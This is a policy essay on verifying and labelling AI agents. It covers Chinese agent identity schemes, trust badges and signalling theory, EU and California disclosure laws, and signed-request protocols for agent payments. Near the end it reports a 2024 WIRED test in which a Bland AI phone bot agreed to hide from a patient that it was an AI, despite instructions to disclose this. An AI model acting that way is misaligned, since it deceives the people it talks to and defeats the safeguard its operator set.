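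The ministry's part of the system is already in force. Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025) explains that measures China issued in May 2025 let people verify themselves to online services without disclosing their identity in plain text. The agent part was due to open to the public in the third quarter of 2026. He and colleagues wrote before the launch and give no figures on its use. They say that no law requires anyone to link an agent, but that pressure to do so will grow as more services demand proof.

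He and colleagues acknowledge the design's limits. The two agencies belong to the same state, and no technical barrier stops an authority with power over both from joining the halves. Neither agency notifies the person. No auditor can check a whole trace, because anyone who could compare both agencies' logs could also identify people. The Center can see all of one person's agents as a single profile, and one order would be enough to link that profile to a name.

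A cryptographic alternative would require several independent key holders to cooperate before anyone could identify a person. He and his colleagues concede that this would resist abuse better, but they expect that the state would appoint the key holders anyway. They say nobody should deploy a system like theirs where courts do not credibly constrain the authority that does the tracing, but they decline to say whether China meets that test. The privacy of the whole design depends on whether it does, so somebody who did not build the system needs to answer that question.

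### Fraud under a verified name

The most obvious objection to identity checks is that a verified person can still defraud people. Supporters reply that fewer will try if victims can have them traced. This argument is persuasive when the fraudster, the victim and the court are in the same country. It is much weaker across borders, partly because an organised gang can choose the country where it verifies itself. He and colleagues say that countries have no agreements yet to recognise each other's agent identities, and they predict that countries with strong courts will refuse tracing requests from countries without them.

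Tracing is also slow for the victim, even domestically. Under the Chinese design, a defrauded customer cannot find out who ran the agent and has to persuade the authorities to start a trace. A platform also cannot effectively ban the person who ran it, because that person can link a new agent and return.

Agents with honest owners can also cause harm that identity checks don't prevent. Otsuka and colleagues note that the same model can respond differently to the same input, so a credential that confirms an agent's identity cannot guarantee its behavior. If a well-meaning owner's agent sends a thousand people bad financial advice, even an identity check that works perfectly only lets them find out who is responsible.

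Scammers can also hire stand-ins. He and colleagues say every real-name system has produced a market in verified accounts, and they expect theirs to do the same. A trace would then correctly lead to someone who was paid to sit through a face scan. The Chinese design makes this cheaper by verifying each person only once. If a stand-in charged $200 per scan (an invented figure), 1,000 agents would cost the scammer $200,000 if each needed its own scan, but only 20 cents each if one scan covered them all. That is far less than the $8 a month that Twitter charged for a blue check. Facebook Verified could have the same weakness, since Meta hasn't stated a limit on how many accounts one face can verify.

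The best reply is that the Center can revoke all 1,000 agents at once, because they are tied to one reference number, and the scammer then has to find another stand-in. How much this helps depends on how many victims the agents reach first. The Center may act only on a formal request from an authorised government agency, and He and colleagues say it is still unsettled which agencies qualify and how a blocked person could appeal. A cap on agents per person would also make things harder for the scammer, but it would somewhat inconvenience honest people who run many.

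### The cost to anonymous speakers

An identity rule for agents also applies, in effect, to the people who use them. If an employee asked an agent to post about safety violations at work, the post could be traced back to the employee.

South Korea's compulsory identity rule for people had discouraging results. From 2007, large websites had to confirm the identity of anyone who posted comments. In 2011, hackers stole the personal data of about 35 million users from one of the country's biggest internet companies. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule the next year, finding that it restricted free speech without clearly reducing illegal posts, and that users had moved to foreign sites. A compulsory face scan would also shut out people whom the software fails to recognise. He et al. acknowledge that these failures are more common in some demographic groups than in others.

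Britain makes verification optional, so anonymous users can stay but may lose readers who filter them out. Another way to limit the harm is to demand proof of identity only for some actions. According to He and colleagues, a designer can choose whether an agent leaves an identifiable record for every message, for every call to a service, once per session, or never. A rule could require proof when an agent makes a payment but not when it posts. That would protect the employee, and it fits Chan, Kolt and colleagues' emphasis on high-impact uses. But many frauds begin with an ordinary message, and in those the victim makes the payment, so a check on the agent's own payments would miss them.

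### Proving only that someone is a person

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) offers a different answer to the privacy objection. A personhood credential lets someone prove to a website that they are a real person without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, checks that the applicant is a person and has not already received a credential from it. The holder then uses the credential under a different pseudonym on each site. Cryptography prevents the issuer and the sites from linking those pseudonyms to each other or to the person, even if they pool their records.

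This protects people from the state as well as from businesses, which split-knowledge binding does not. It also lets a site ban somebody it cannot name, because the same credential produces the same pseudonym when that person returns. And it can limit numbers. If Moltbook had allowed five agents per credential, its roughly 17,000 owners could have registered at most 85,000 agents between them, against the 1.6 million it reported. (An owner with credentials from several issuers could have registered more.)

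The privacy depends on the engineering, and the European Union's digital identity wallet, a related project, shows how it can fall short. EU law forbids issuers from obtaining data to track how people use their wallets, but He and colleagues point out that the planned formats repeat the same issuer signature each time a user presents a credential. An issuer that colluded with a website could recognise its own signature and link the visit to the user.

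A personhood credential proves very little about an agent. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues suggest that people could use one to show that an agent acts for a real person, which would help sites turn away agents that have nobody behind them. The credential would not show who operates the agent or what the principal has allowed it to do. Holders could also lend or sell their credentials, so the market in stand-ins would remain. And because nobody can trace the holder, a victim of fraud would have no one to sue. An airline that accepts a booking from an agent with such a credential knows that a person is behind the agent, but can't use the credential to identify that person if the payment turns out to be stolen.

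## The case that any visible mark of trust will be misused

Better identity checks lead people to trust a badge more, which makes it more valuable to scammers. Pessimists about trust marks think scammers will eventually buy, steal or copy any mark that people rely on, until it carries little information about who holds it. On this view, platforms should not put a visible trust mark on AI agents, no matter how carefully they check the agents.

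Websites and email services have tried several such marks since the 1990s, so there is a record to test the argument against.

### Why a good mark has to cost a cheat more

In *Job Market Signaling* (1973), the economist Michael Spence worked out when a signal can separate good applicants from bad ones. Employers in his model can see how much education applicants have, but not how productive they are. Suppose some workers are worth 1 to an employer and others 2. Each unit of education costs the weaker workers 1, in money and effort, and the stronger workers half as much. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least 1.5 units and 1 to everyone else.

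A weaker worker who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 available without studying, while a stronger worker would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Only the stronger workers study, so the employer's rule is right, even though education in this example teaches nobody anything useful. If studying cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the employer would learn nothing from it.

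X's blue check fails this test because it costs everyone the same $8 a month. It may even attract scammers more than honest users, because scammers can expect to make money from it.

The sociologist Diego Gambetta applied the same reasoning to deception. He uses the word "mimic" for someone who displays the signs of a quality they lack. Social Science Bites' *Diego Gambetta on Signaling Theory* (2021) describes his research on taxi drivers in Belfast and New York, who had to judge at a glance whether a person hailing them was safe to pick up. A robber can easily dress and behave like an ordinary passenger, so a driver learns little from a smile or a tidy coat.

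*Why are some animal and human signals honest while others are deceptive*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, describes a newer theory in biology that signals stay honest when deceivers lose by deceiving, regardless of how much honest signallers give up. This suggests that penalizing cheats would work better for badges than charging everyone a high price.

### When a badge pays for a scammer

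A scammer profits from a badge if

*N* × *g* × *L* > *c* + *r*

where *N* is the number of targets, *g* is the increase in the success rate that the badge brings, *L* is the loss per victim, *c* is the price of the badge, and *r* is what the scammer loses if the issuer revokes it.

Suppose a scam has 10,000 targets and takes $500 from each victim. If an $8 badge raises the success rate by 0.01 percentage points, it brings in one extra victim and $500. The badge is worth buying even though it makes no difference to 9,999 of the 10,000 targets. A scammer who has nothing to lose if the badge is revoked recovers the $8, on average, after reaching 160 people.

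| Case | Targets a scammer must reach to break even |
|---|---|
| As above | 160 |
| The badge persuades ten times as many extra victims | 16 |
| The badge persuades a tenth as many | 1,600 |
| The price rises to $80 | 1,600 |
| The price stays at $8, but a cheat also forfeits a $500 deposit | 10,160 |

The second row illustrates the pessimists' argument. The issuer could offset a tenfold rise in trust by charging ten times as much, but honest users would have to pay the higher price too. Only the deposit would make this scam unprofitable, and the scammer would lose just $8. A deposit meets Spence's condition, because an honest holder eventually gets it back. But it does nothing against a thief who takes over someone else's badge, because the rightful holder paid the deposit.

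### Trust seals

TRUSTe, the best known of the early certifiers, let approved websites show its seal on their sign-up and checkout pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, checked whether those sites deserved the seal. He looked up how about half a million popular sites had done in automated tests by SiteAdvisor, whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's software gave each site a new email address to see how much junk mail followed, and installed any programs the site offered to see if they contained spyware.

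Of the 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, 5.4% were untrustworthy by these tests, against 2.5% of sites without it. Untrustworthy sites were 2.2 times as likely as trustworthy ones to hold the seal, so a shopper who saw it should have become more wary. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for each site's traffic and type, and when he compared only sites with forms or downloads, which can fail more of the tests.

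TRUSTe did little to detect or punish dishonest companies. It relied mainly on applicants' self-assessments, collected up to $7,999 a year from the companies it certified, and had revoked only two seals in ten years. It concluded that none of the 3,416 complaints it had received since January 2003 required a member to change anything.

TRUSTe (2006) rejected Edelman's finding when an early version came out. It said 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and all the successful ones had to change something first. Edelman's tests also covered conduct outside TRUSTe's rules, which governed what sites did with personal information but didn't limit how much email they sent. One certified site, which offered "free" gifts, had a privacy policy that allowed it to share addresses, and a test address given to it received 485 emails a week. Edelman answers that users took the seal as a general sign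 of good business practice. Many people read too much into the blue check in the same way.

In theory, a worthless seal should disappear because shoppers learn to ignore it and companies then stop paying for it. Edelman suggests that TRUSTe's seal survived because people learn slowly, so less reputable sites could benefit for years from the first members' good reputation. Archived membership lists fit this explanation. None of the 61 members in July 1998 was untrustworthy, but 3.4% of the 1,554 members in January 2006 were. These figures are approximate because Edelman had to judge the old members by their later behaviour.

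A rival seal, BBBOnLine's privacy seal, did better. BBBOnLine examined applicants in detail and required them to belong to a local Better Business Bureau. Only 3 of its 287 sites in the sample were untrustworthy. That is too few to prove much, and Edelman's estimate for sites with forms or downloads suggests the opposite, though neither result is statistically significant. The strict checks also created a backlog, and BBBOnLine had issued only 631 of these seals when it closed the programme to new applicants.

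### The padlock and the company name

The browser padlock showed only that the connection to a site was encrypted and that the site's owner had proved control of its domain name. Website owners could get the necessary certificate easily and cheaply, according to *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), a study by researchers at Google. A phisher who had just registered a lookalike domain could get one too.

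In May 2023, Google announced in the Chromium Blog's *An Update on the Lock Icon* that Chrome would drop its padlock icon. By then, more than 95% of page loads in Chrome on Windows used HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that the padlock indicated. In a 2021 Google study, only 11% of participants understood precisely what the icon meant, according to Help Net Security's *Google Chrome will lose the “lock” icon for HTTPS-secured sites*. Google said that nearly all phishing sites used HTTPS and so displayed the padlock. The FBI and others were already telling people that the padlock did not mean a site was safe, according to HKCERT's *Google will remove secure website indicators in Chrome 117*. Chrome replaced the padlock with a "tune" icon, which looks like a settings button and does not suggest trustworthiness.

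The padlock meant only that the connection was encrypted, which was still true when it appeared on a phishing site, but people read more into the symbol anyway.

Some browsers also displayed a company's legal name beside the web address. To get this, a site needed an "extended validation" certificate, which cost more and took days or weeks of checks. Even so, one researcher obtained a certificate for a company called "Identity Verified". Another obtained one for a "Stripe, Inc." incorporated in a different state from the well-known payments firm of the same name. Both companies existed, so neither certificate was false.

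Thompson and colleagues tested whether the company name affected what people did. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid it from 1% of users and kept showing it to a control group of another 1%, with millions of users in each group. Both groups submitted about 43 forms per 100 visits to sites with these certificates, and they were about equally likely to let Chrome fill in their card details. People who could not see the name opened the site information panel on 0.02% of page loads, compared with 0.25% for those who could. Only one of the 20 most visited sites had significantly fewer visits after a correction for the number of comparisons.

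The experiment imitates an attack in which a fake site is a perfect copy except for the missing name, so it doesn't show whether a missing name would help someone who also noticed a strange address. But the researchers' surveys were no more encouraging. No more than 8% of people in any group remarked on the wrong country beside the company name on a PayPal or HSBC login page.

Hunt writes in *How Everything We're Told About Website Identity Assurance is Wrong* that Chrome and Firefox both announced in August 2019 that they would drop the display. Hofmann explained in *Intent to Ship* (2019) that Firefox moved the information into a panel that users have to open.

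Companies that sell certificates objected. Callan (2019), writing for one of them, Sectigo, called the certificates highly effective in *It's Time to Improve Website Identity Indicators, Not Remove Them*. Sectigo's podcast episode *Root Causes 32* (2019) cites university research that found much less phishing and malware on sites with company-name certificates. Sectigo has an obvious interest in this finding, but it is compatible with Google's. Criminals may have stayed away because the certificates were expensive and hardly anybody looked at the name, so *g* was close to zero. If browsers had redesigned the display and people had come to rely on it, the "Stripe, Inc." trick might have become worth the trouble.

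### Gmail's check mark

In May 2023 Google began putting a blue check mark beside the names of certain companies in Gmail. Morris (2023) reports in *Gmail gets on board the blue checkmark bandwagon* that the mark was meant to help people spot scammers. To qualify, a company needs a certificate showing that it owns its logo, and its messages must pass technical checks of their origin. According to Google's *Learn about verified emails*, the check mark means a message is authenticated and authorised to show the logo.

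Within a month, Chris Plummer, a cybersecurity professional in New Hampshire, received a scam email that appeared to come from the delivery company UPS, with the check mark. CyberScoop's *Security professional's tweet forces big change to Google email authentication* describes what followed. Google had accepted either of two standards as proof of origin. One of them, SPF, checks whether the domain's owner has approved the sending server. Such checks are unreliable for forwarded mail, and this message had passed through Microsoft's servers on its way to Gmail. The scammer did not have to buy a check mark or deceive the issuer of UPS's certificate.

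Plummer reported the problem on 31 May, and Google closed his report as "intended behavior". After he appealed and complained on Twitter, it reopened the case the next day. It then began to require DKIM, a stricter standard under which the sender digitally signs each message. Another researcher had reproduced the trick through Microsoft 365, but Microsoft said catching such messages was the receiving provider's job.

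Pessimists can point out that the check mark made this fake more convincing than it would have been a month earlier, but Google changed the rule within weeks and kept the check mark. It could do so because its software tests every message, so a stricter test applies to all later mail at once. To tighten its rule, Twitter would have had to recheck every badge holder.

### Warnings instead of marks

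Thompson and colleagues recommend that browsers interrupt users when something looks wrong, such as a domain that closely resembles a popular one, instead of relying on people to notice reassuring symbols. Scammers have no reason to copy a warning. They will try to avoid triggering it, but then they have to fool the software that raises it as well as the user.

For AI agents, this would mean that a platform checks them in the background, shows nothing when they pass, and interrupts the user with a warning when they fail. This approach depends on the software detecting the fraud, and a new agent with a clean record and a plausible story might not trigger any warning.

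Removing marks also does not stop people from judging by appearances. Thompson and colleagues showed 1,180 Americans a Google login page whose address belonged to tinyurl.com. When asked to identify the site, 85% said it was Google, and those who felt comfortable logging in mostly said the page looked familiar or they trusted Google. A scammer can copy a logo and layout for free. If platforms removed every badge, scammers would put more effort into names, photos and follower counts.

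Honest people can also lose out when they have no credible way to show their honesty. Gambetta found that even Black taxi drivers in New York would not pick up young Black people, because genuine passengers had no easy way to prove they were genuine. New businesses and unknown people would be in a similar position if users relied on familiar names instead.

### Marks that have held up better

Some marks are much harder for a scammer to get. Only US government bodies may register a web address ending in .gov, and only banks and a few related organisations may register one ending in .bank. A scammer can register a lookalike .com address in minutes, but has to pass as a town or a bank to get one of these. Still, in 2019 someone obtained a .gov address by posing as the mayor of a small town. The argument for these addresses rests mainly on their design, and a count of fraudulent sites, like Edelman's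 for trust seals, would be better evidence.

The design helps because the claim is narrow and the registry can check it against official records. A bank also has a licence to lose, so *r* is far larger than the price of a web address. The registry can suspend an address if its holder turns out to be an impostor.

It also matters who suffers when a check fails. Fearon (2013), in *Strategic dynamics of social mimicry*, turned Gambetta's idea into a game between mimics and someone who can pay to inspect them. Inspection is worthwhile once the share of mimics among those who claim a status exceeds

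*d* / (*l* × (1 − *p*))

where *d* is the cost of an inspection, *l* is the inspector's loss from missing a mimic, and *p* is the chance that a mimic passes anyway. Suppose an inspection costs $2 and catches half of all mimics, and each one missed costs the inspector $400. The threshold is then 1%. If mimics exceed it, inspections increase and mimicry stops paying. If they fall below it, inspectors relax and more mimics try. The share therefore settles at 1%.

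If the inspector's loss rises to $4,000, the share of mimics falls to 0.1%. This contradicts the simplest version of the pessimists' argument, because higher stakes can make mimicry rarer. Within this range, the share does not depend on how much mimics stand to gain. But if inspections are unreliable and the prize is large enough, mimics will try even when they are certain to be inspected.

Fearon's inspector bears the loss from a missed mimic, but a platform that issues badges mostly does not. If a scam costs a user $400 and the platform only $2, the platform's threshold is 200%, so inspection would lose it money even if every applicant were a scammer. A group of banks, insurers and their trade associations runs .bank, and its members have more reason than such a platform to care when someone impersonates a bank.

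### Whether an agent label could share these traits

A label for a bank's own agent could work much like a .bank address. It would certify only that the agent acts for a particular licensed bank, which an issuer could check against a public register. The bank would have a lot to lose by misusing it.

Most agents will belong to people and small companies with no licence to lose. An issuer could demand a deposit from them, but $500 would shut out many honest users along with the scammers. It could also examine each agent's behaviour, as BBBOnLine examined its applicants, but that programme struggled with a few hundred websites, and an operator can change an agent's instructions the day after it passes.

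Fast revocation would help only if it came before the scammer had earned back the price of the label. In the invented example, that takes 160 targets, which an agent sending ten messages a second would reach in 16 seconds. An issuer is unlikely to notice a complaint in that time, let alone investigate it. A platform could instead limit each newly labelled agent to 100 strangers until it has reviewed how those conversations went. The label would then bring the scammer an average of $5, less than its $8 price. A patient scammer could behave well until the platform lifted the limit, but would at least have to spend time and effort on every new label.

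## The case for saying "this is an AI" and nothing more

A scammer would want a label meant for a bank's agent because it shows people that a bank stands behind the agent. A label that says only "this is an AI" would be of little use to a scammer, because it doesn't indicate who runs the agent or whether they are honest. So *g* from the previous section, the increase in a scam's success rate due to the label, should be close to zero. It may even be negative, since few people become more willing to send money when they learn that they are talking to software. A scammer can still write "I am your bank's AI assistant", but that trick relies on the bank's name, which the scammer could use without the label.

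The notice also puts very little burden on honest people. Nobody has to show a passport or sit through a face scan, and an employee whose agent posts about safety violations at work can label the posts without giving her name.

People also want to know what they are dealing with, and often can't tell. The legislator behind a 2025 California bill argued that people have a right to know "who—or what—they are interacting with online" (California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *AB 410*, 2025). The committee cites a study by Kristina Radivojevic and colleagues in which most of about 1,000 participants could not tell social media posts by humans from those by bots.

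### Europe's rule on interaction

Disclosure laws impose two duties. An interaction duty applies when someone is dealing with an AI, as when a chatbot has to disclose that it is an AI. A content duty applies to what an AI has made, such as a picture, wherever it ends up. An agent can fall under one, both or neither.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to make sure people are told they are interacting with an AI. A provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and offers it under their own name. Providers outside the EU have the same duty if people use the system's output in the EU. According to the European Commission's *Article 50*, people must get this information clearly and no later than the first interaction.

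The exception for obvious cases depends on what is clear to someone "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect", and the European Commission's guidelines limit it to cases that leave almost no doubt. A coding assistant that only professional developers can use would qualify, but a helpdesk chatbot would not, even though most people know such chatbots exist.

The European Commission (2026) approved a draft of the guidelines in July, but they would apply only after formal adoption. By 5 November, the Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) described them as adopted and offered 23 language versions.

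The guidelines cover agents that can interact with people while making bookings, handling correspondence, negotiating or buying things. When a provider can't know in advance whom an agent will meet, which is often the case, the European Commission expects it to design the agent to identify itself as an AI whenever it is reasonably likely to be dealing with a human. The agent should also answer honestly when anyone asks what it is. A line in the terms of use, an invisible watermark or the word "assistant" does not satisfy the duty. One prominent notice at the start is usually enough, but the Commission expects reminders where people are easily misled, for instance in financial advice.

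An agent that posts on a social network and answers replies therefore has to identify itself. An agent that only broadcasts may be exempt, because the guidelines define interaction as a capacity for two-way exchange. If the user properly reviews the agent's draft and sends it personally, the interaction duty does not apply. An agent making a purchase has to disclose that it is an AI if it negotiates with a person, for example over a used car, but not if it pays through a shop's automated checkout.

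The Commission also wants agents to name their principals. This weakens the argument that a scammer has no name to borrow, since an agent could falsely claim to act for Eli Lilly. The Commission suggests that agents could prove such details with digital credentials, but does not require it. The Act itself requires only that people be told they are dealing with an AI, so the EU's Court of Justice could decide that an agent need not name its principal.

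### Rules on generated content

Article 50 also requires providers to put machine-readable marks in synthetic audio, images, video and text. Providers of systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

Deployers, meaning those who use the system professionally, must visibly label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest. The text needs no label if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Purely personal use is exempt, so a hobbyist whose agent posts political commentary does not have to label the text. But the agent's provider still has to mark the text, and the agent has to say it is an AI if it talks with readers.

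China's labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025. They require visible labels and hidden metadata on AI-generated images, audio and video (Rijo, 2026, *AI disclosure label*). The rules apply to the content rather than the account, so an agent that posts a synthetic picture needs a label on the picture, but an agent that pays for groceries doesn't need one.

California's AI Transparency Act took effect on 2 August 2026, according to Ungovr, a tracker of AI laws. It requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio. An amendment by the California Legislature bars sites that host AI generators from knowingly offering ones that omit this disclosure, starting in January 2027. The hidden disclosure requirement does not cover text, which is most of what an agent on a social network produces.

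### California's bot law and later state laws

California has had an interaction duty since July 2019, when what Perkins Coie's *I Am Robot* (2019) calls the first such regulation in the US took effect. It is narrow. Under the text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 17941*, using a bot is illegal only if the user:

- intends to mislead someone about its artificial identity;
- does so to deceive that person knowingly about the content of the communication;
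- wants to encourage a sale or purchase, or to influence a vote.

The law does not hold people liable if they disclose that they are using a bot. It arguably does not cover a bot that fakes romantic interest and then asks for a gift, since a gift is neither a sale nor a vote. The law defines a bot as an account whose posts or actions are all, or substantially all, automated, so an account that a person shares with an agent may not count.

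The 2025 bill, AB 410, would have removed most of these limits. It would have required any bot that a reasonable person could mistake for a human to identify itself at first contact and answer truthfully when asked. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objected that a rule covering harmless bots as well as deceptive ones would violate the constitutional right to free speech. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called this debatable, because courts routinely uphold disclosure requirements and a language model's output may be only loosely connected to anyone's expression. But it accepted that the bill might infringe the rights of someone who carefully tuned a bot to express their own views.

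Legislators held the bill in committee on 29 August 2025, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2025), and it died there. California has instead added laws for particular kinds of chatbot. One, in effect since January 2026, covers companion chatbots, which simulate relationships with their users. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, according to Olshan's *Looking ahead to 2026* (2025). Another, signed on 28 September 2026, covers customer service chatbots at businesses with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It forbids these businesses to present a chatbot as a human and requires a notice where customers are likely to be misled, according to GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026).

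Other states have passed similar laws. In 2025 Maine required businesses to tell consumers about chatbots that could pass for people, and New York required AI companions to remind users at intervals that they are not talking to a human. These laws deal mostly with a company's software talking to a customer, and do much less about a customer's agent talking to a company or a stranger.

| Rule | Kind of duty | An agent that posts for a user | An agent that pays for a user |
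|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(1) | Interaction | Covered if it can converse with people | Covered if it deals with a person, but not at an automated checkout |
| EU, Article 50(2) and (4) | Content | Hidden marks; visible labels for some professional uses | Not covered for the payment itself |
| California, 2019 bot law | Interaction | Covered only if it deceives people to make a sale or sway a vote | Rarely covered |
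| California, companion and customer service laws | Interaction | Generally not covered | Generally not covered |
| California, AI Transparency Act | Content | Images, video and audio | Not covered |
| China, labelling measures | Content | Covered for synthetic media in the post | Not covered |

### What silence comes to mean

The main objection to disclosure rules is that only honest operators will comply. The California committee, though sympathetic to AB 410, acknowledged that bad actors would probably not disclose their bots.

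When most agents are labelled, people have more reason to assume that an unlabelled account is human, and a scammer can exploit this by leaving an agent unlabelled. Suppose a platform has 1,000 accounts, of which 800 belong to humans and 200 to agents. Without labels, an account picked at random has an 80% chance of being human. If 160 of the agents declare themselves, 800 of the 840 unlabelled accounts are human, or about 95%. Each of the 40 undeclared agents is then much easier to mistake for a person.

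In general, with *H* humans, *A* agents and a share *d* of agents that declare themselves,

share of unlabelled accounts that are human = *H* / (*H* + (1 − *d*)*A*)

| Agents that declare themselves | Silent agents | Unlabelled accounts that are human |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 200 | 80% |
| 80% | 40 | 95.2% |
| 95% | 10 | 98.8% |
| 99% | 2 | 99.8% |

As more agents comply with the rule, those that stay silent become more convincing. Fraud need not increase overall, because the rule might also drive out some fraudulent agents. But if only honest operators start complying, there are as many fraudulent agents as before, and people have more reason to take them for humans.

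Human accounts can also be scams. Suppose that all 40 silent agents are scams, along with 40 of the 800 human accounts. Then 80 of the 840 unlabelled accounts, or 9.5%, are scams, compared with 8% of all accounts on the platform and none of the labelled agents. The rule makes an unlabelled account more likely to be human, but that account is also slightly more likely than the average account to be a scam. People would therefore be wrong to feel safer because they think they are talking to a person.

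If only honest agents carry a bare AI label, users may notice and start to treat it as a trust mark, even though nobody designed it as one. A scammer can then add the label for free. On the same figures, if all 40 silent agents did so, a fifth of the labelled accounts would be scams.

### Punishing silence

Defenders of disclosure reply that failing to disclose an AI is itself an offence, and often easier to prove than fraud. Under the EU's interaction duty, an authority does not have to show that anyone lost money. California's 2019 law lacks much of this advantage because it requires proof of intent to deceive.

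The maximum fine under Article 50 is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized firms it is whichever is lower, so a company with a turnover of €1 million could pay at most €30,000. Under California's new customer service law, the maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one. These fines may persuade an honest company to add an AI notice to its chatbot, but a gang that already risks prison for fraud has little reason to care about them. To fine the gang, an authority would first have to find out who ran the agent, which a bare AI notice does not reveal.

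Fines could do more good against the companies that supply agents. If every commercial agent disclosed that it was an AI and refused to deny it, a scammer would have to defeat that safeguard or build an agent from freely available software. Article 50 covers open-source systems too, but that helps little when the builder is anonymous. Such safeguards have sometimes failed. The California committee describes a 2024 WIRED test in which a phone bot from Bland AI, despite instructions to disclose that it was an AI, readily agreed to hide this from a patient in a mock call from a dermatology office.

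No regulator appears to have announced a fine under Article 50 in its first four months. National authorities do most of the enforcement, while the Commission's AI Office handles systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models and systems integrated into the very largest platforms and search engines. According to a European Parliament briefing cited in Yicai's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), only eight member states had notified the Commission of their contact points for market surveillance by March 2026, though the deadline was August 2025.

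California's 2019 bot law had no enforcement mechanism of its own. AB 410 would have added civil penalties and named the prosecutors who could seek them. The committee's discussion of the bot law, written nearly six years after the law took effect, describes no case brought under it.

### Platforms that add the label themselves

A platform could also label the agents that don't label themselves. In Europe, Article 50 puts no duty on platforms that only carry other people's AI content, though the European Commission strongly encourages them to preserve existing labels and help people detect such content. California's 2019 law puts no duty on platforms either. China's measures do require platforms to check uploads for hidden marks and to flag content they suspect is synthetic.

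Detection would have to work well for this to help. Radivojevic and colleagues also tested platforms' bot policies with accounts run by AI models. The platforms neither detected nor removed them, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Platforms do catch many cruder fakes. Meta acted against 1.4 billion accounts in the last quarter of 2024, yet estimated that about 3% of accounts were fake.

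Platforms also label things wrongly. In May 2024 Meta introduced a "Made with AI" label and applied it to real photographs that people had retouched with AI tools. Photographers complained, and Meta renamed it "AI info" that July, as Rijo recounts. Mislabeling an account would matter more, since it would tell other users that a real person was a machine.

Suppose a detector on the invented platform catches 90% of the 40 silent agents and wrongly flags 2% of the 800 humans. It labels 36 agents and 16 people, so nearly a third of the new labels are false. Users benefit from meeting far fewer hidden agents. But the four agents it missed are now among 788 unlabelled accounts, 99.5% of which are human, and the 16 mislabelled people need some way to prove that they are not software.

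### What the label does for lawful agents

Most of the agents people deal with may well be lawful, and the notice is useful for those too. Someone who knows that a reply about a tax deadline came from software can decide to check it. A small business that receives 50 enquiries labelled as AI in an hour can tell that they may not represent 50 interested customers.

The California committee also hoped that labels on honest bots would teach people how common bots are and make them more vigilant. That could happen, but the labels could also teach people to expect bots to identify themselves, and so make them less wary of unlabeled accounts.

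The notice is most useful when the reader can act on it. California's customer service law requires large businesses to let customers ask for a human during business hours. The business must then make a good-faith effort to connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. A customer whose refund request has stalled has a reason to use that right after learning that the other party is a chatbot.

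## The case for credentials that machines check

An AI notice helps only if somebody reads it and knows what to do next. Badges had the same weakness, because a user who saw a blue check beside a reply had a second or two to decide what it meant and no way to test it. Supporters of agent credentials think badges failed for this reason and that software should do the checking instead. A shop's server can check who signed a request, what the agent's principal has allowed and whether the permission has expired. It can repeat those checks on every request in a fraction of a second, and a familiar logo doesn't affect the result.

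Signatures also prevent some tricks that worked on badges. Anyone can paste a check mark into a profile photo, but a copied signature is valid only for the message its owner signed.

### How a signed request works

An agent's operator generates two linked numbers, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that it publishes. The agent signs with the private key. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature but not to make one.

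In a toy version, the public key is the pair 3 and 33, and the private key is 7. The agent turns its request into a number, say 4, and raises it to the power of 7, which gives 16,384. Dividing that by 33 leaves a remainder of 16, which is the signature. The server raises 16 to the power of 3, divides the result (4,096) by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the request. If somebody had altered the request so that its number was 5, the check would still give 4, so the server would reject the request.

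Anyone could work out this private key, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 × 11. Real keys of this kind use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody has a practical way to factor. Many newer systems use different arithmetic, but the two keys do the same jobs. The number that stands for the request is a hash, a short fingerprint that a standard formula computes from a text. Changing one character of the text gives a different hash.

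On the web, a signed request then works as follows:

1. The agent writes its request and adds the current time and an expiry time.
2. It signs them with its private key.
3. It sends everything to the shop, along with the web address where its operator publishes the public key.
4. The shop's server looks up the public key at that address and checks the signature.
5. The server checks that the request has not expired and that nobody has revoked the credential. An issuer can publish a revocation list of the credentials it has withdrawn early, much as card companies once sent shops lists of stolen card numbers.

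The first four steps and the expiry check describe Web Bot Auth, a protocol for automated web traffic. According to Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a valid signature shows that somebody holding a key published at that address signed the message, but not who runs the agent, whether the agent is benign or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them, so it does not stop an agent from abandoning one address and setting up another.

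The minimum signature covers little more than the name of the site. Anyone who intercepts a request signed this way can reuse its signature for a different page or order on the same site until the signature expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. An agent can also sign the page address and a hash of the request's contents, but the protocol doesn't require it to. The minimum may be enough for reading news pages, but not for making a purchase.

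### A $60 purchase

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 and has since donated it to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body that sets login standards. AP2 relies on mandates, which are signed records of what a principal has allowed.

Suppose Ana wants running shoes from a shop called Hillside for no more than $60, and wants her agent to order them by Friday while she is at work. Under AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, the purchase could go like this:

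1. Ana's agent drafts two "open" mandates, which set limits without fixing a final order. The checkout mandate allows one pair of shoes, from a list of three models, at Hillside. The payment mandate allows one payment of up to $60, to Hillside, by Friday. Both contain the agent's public key and expire on Friday night.
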